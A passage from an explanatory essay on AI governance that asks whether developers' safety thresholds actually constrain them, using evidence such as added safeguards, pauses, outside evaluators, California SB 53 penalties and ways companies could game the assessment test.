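Thresholds have affected what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. The measures included tighter security and real-time monitoring. This is good evidence that the companies' frameworks have some substance, although the companies reported it themselves, and they usually give up less by adding safeguards than by stopping.

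A pause is evidence that a threshold works only if the threshold caused it. Anthropic might still have halted its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, or withheld its Mythos model from the public, without any framework. To credit a threshold with either decision, an outsider would need evidence that the threshold required it and that executives would otherwise have gone ahead.

A rule can have substance even if it has never led to a pause. If one major release in ten should trigger it, a company that applied the rule perfectly would still have a 59% chance of getting through five releases without a pause. That chance drops below 5% only after 29 releases, or almost nine years at one release every 110 days. Outsiders can learn more, and sooner, by watching whether the company changes a threshold as models approach it. If the company keeps raising the threshold or making it vaguer, the rule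 may never apply to anything.

#### Who can check, and what happens on breach?

Until recently, outsiders could check very little. METR's team at Anthropic and the EU's AI Office now have the access to check more, but OpenAI's four assessors have not been assigned to do so. A published finding that a developer crossed its own threshold and carried on, or stopped when it should have, would be much better evidence on this question than a description of who has access.

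California's penalties are small. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the law's full duties (about $1.4 million). The European maximum, which rises with a company's worldwide turnover, is a much stronger deterrent.

But a penalty for breaking a promise does little to bind a developer that can withdraw the promise first, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

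#### What would show the test to be wrong?

The five questions are based on the assumption that a rule needs authority, resources, outside checks and penalties to affect what people do. A developer might do badly on all five and still stop when a model crossed its threshold, or do well on the four about its arrangements and carry on anyway. Either result would count against the assumption, and if either were common, the questions would not be measuring substance.

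Before 2005, Responsible Care would have scored badly on outside checks and penalties. The test would have correctly predicted that the code wouldn't reduce pollution, but it would not have predicted the fall in accidents, because it leaves out a company's own reasons for following a rule. In the earlier invented example, those reasons meant that a lower chance of detection was enough to make an empty rule unprofitable.

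This weakness probably matters less for pauses than for accident prevention. A chemical company that prevents an explosion saves its own plant, whereas an AI developer that pauses loses sales to its rivals and mostly protects people outside the company. But if developers came to believe that a disaster would ruin them too, they might keep an unenforceable promise to pause, which the test would wrongly classify as empty.

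Companies could also learn to pass the test without becoming any more willing to stop a valuable model. A developer could, for example, appoint a risk officer, invite an evaluator in and publish a record of minor delays. The third question is the hardest to satisfy this way, provided that outsiders count only decisions in which the company gave up something it valued. An evaluator could ask which release the company most wanted to make that year, and whether anyone had the power to stop it.
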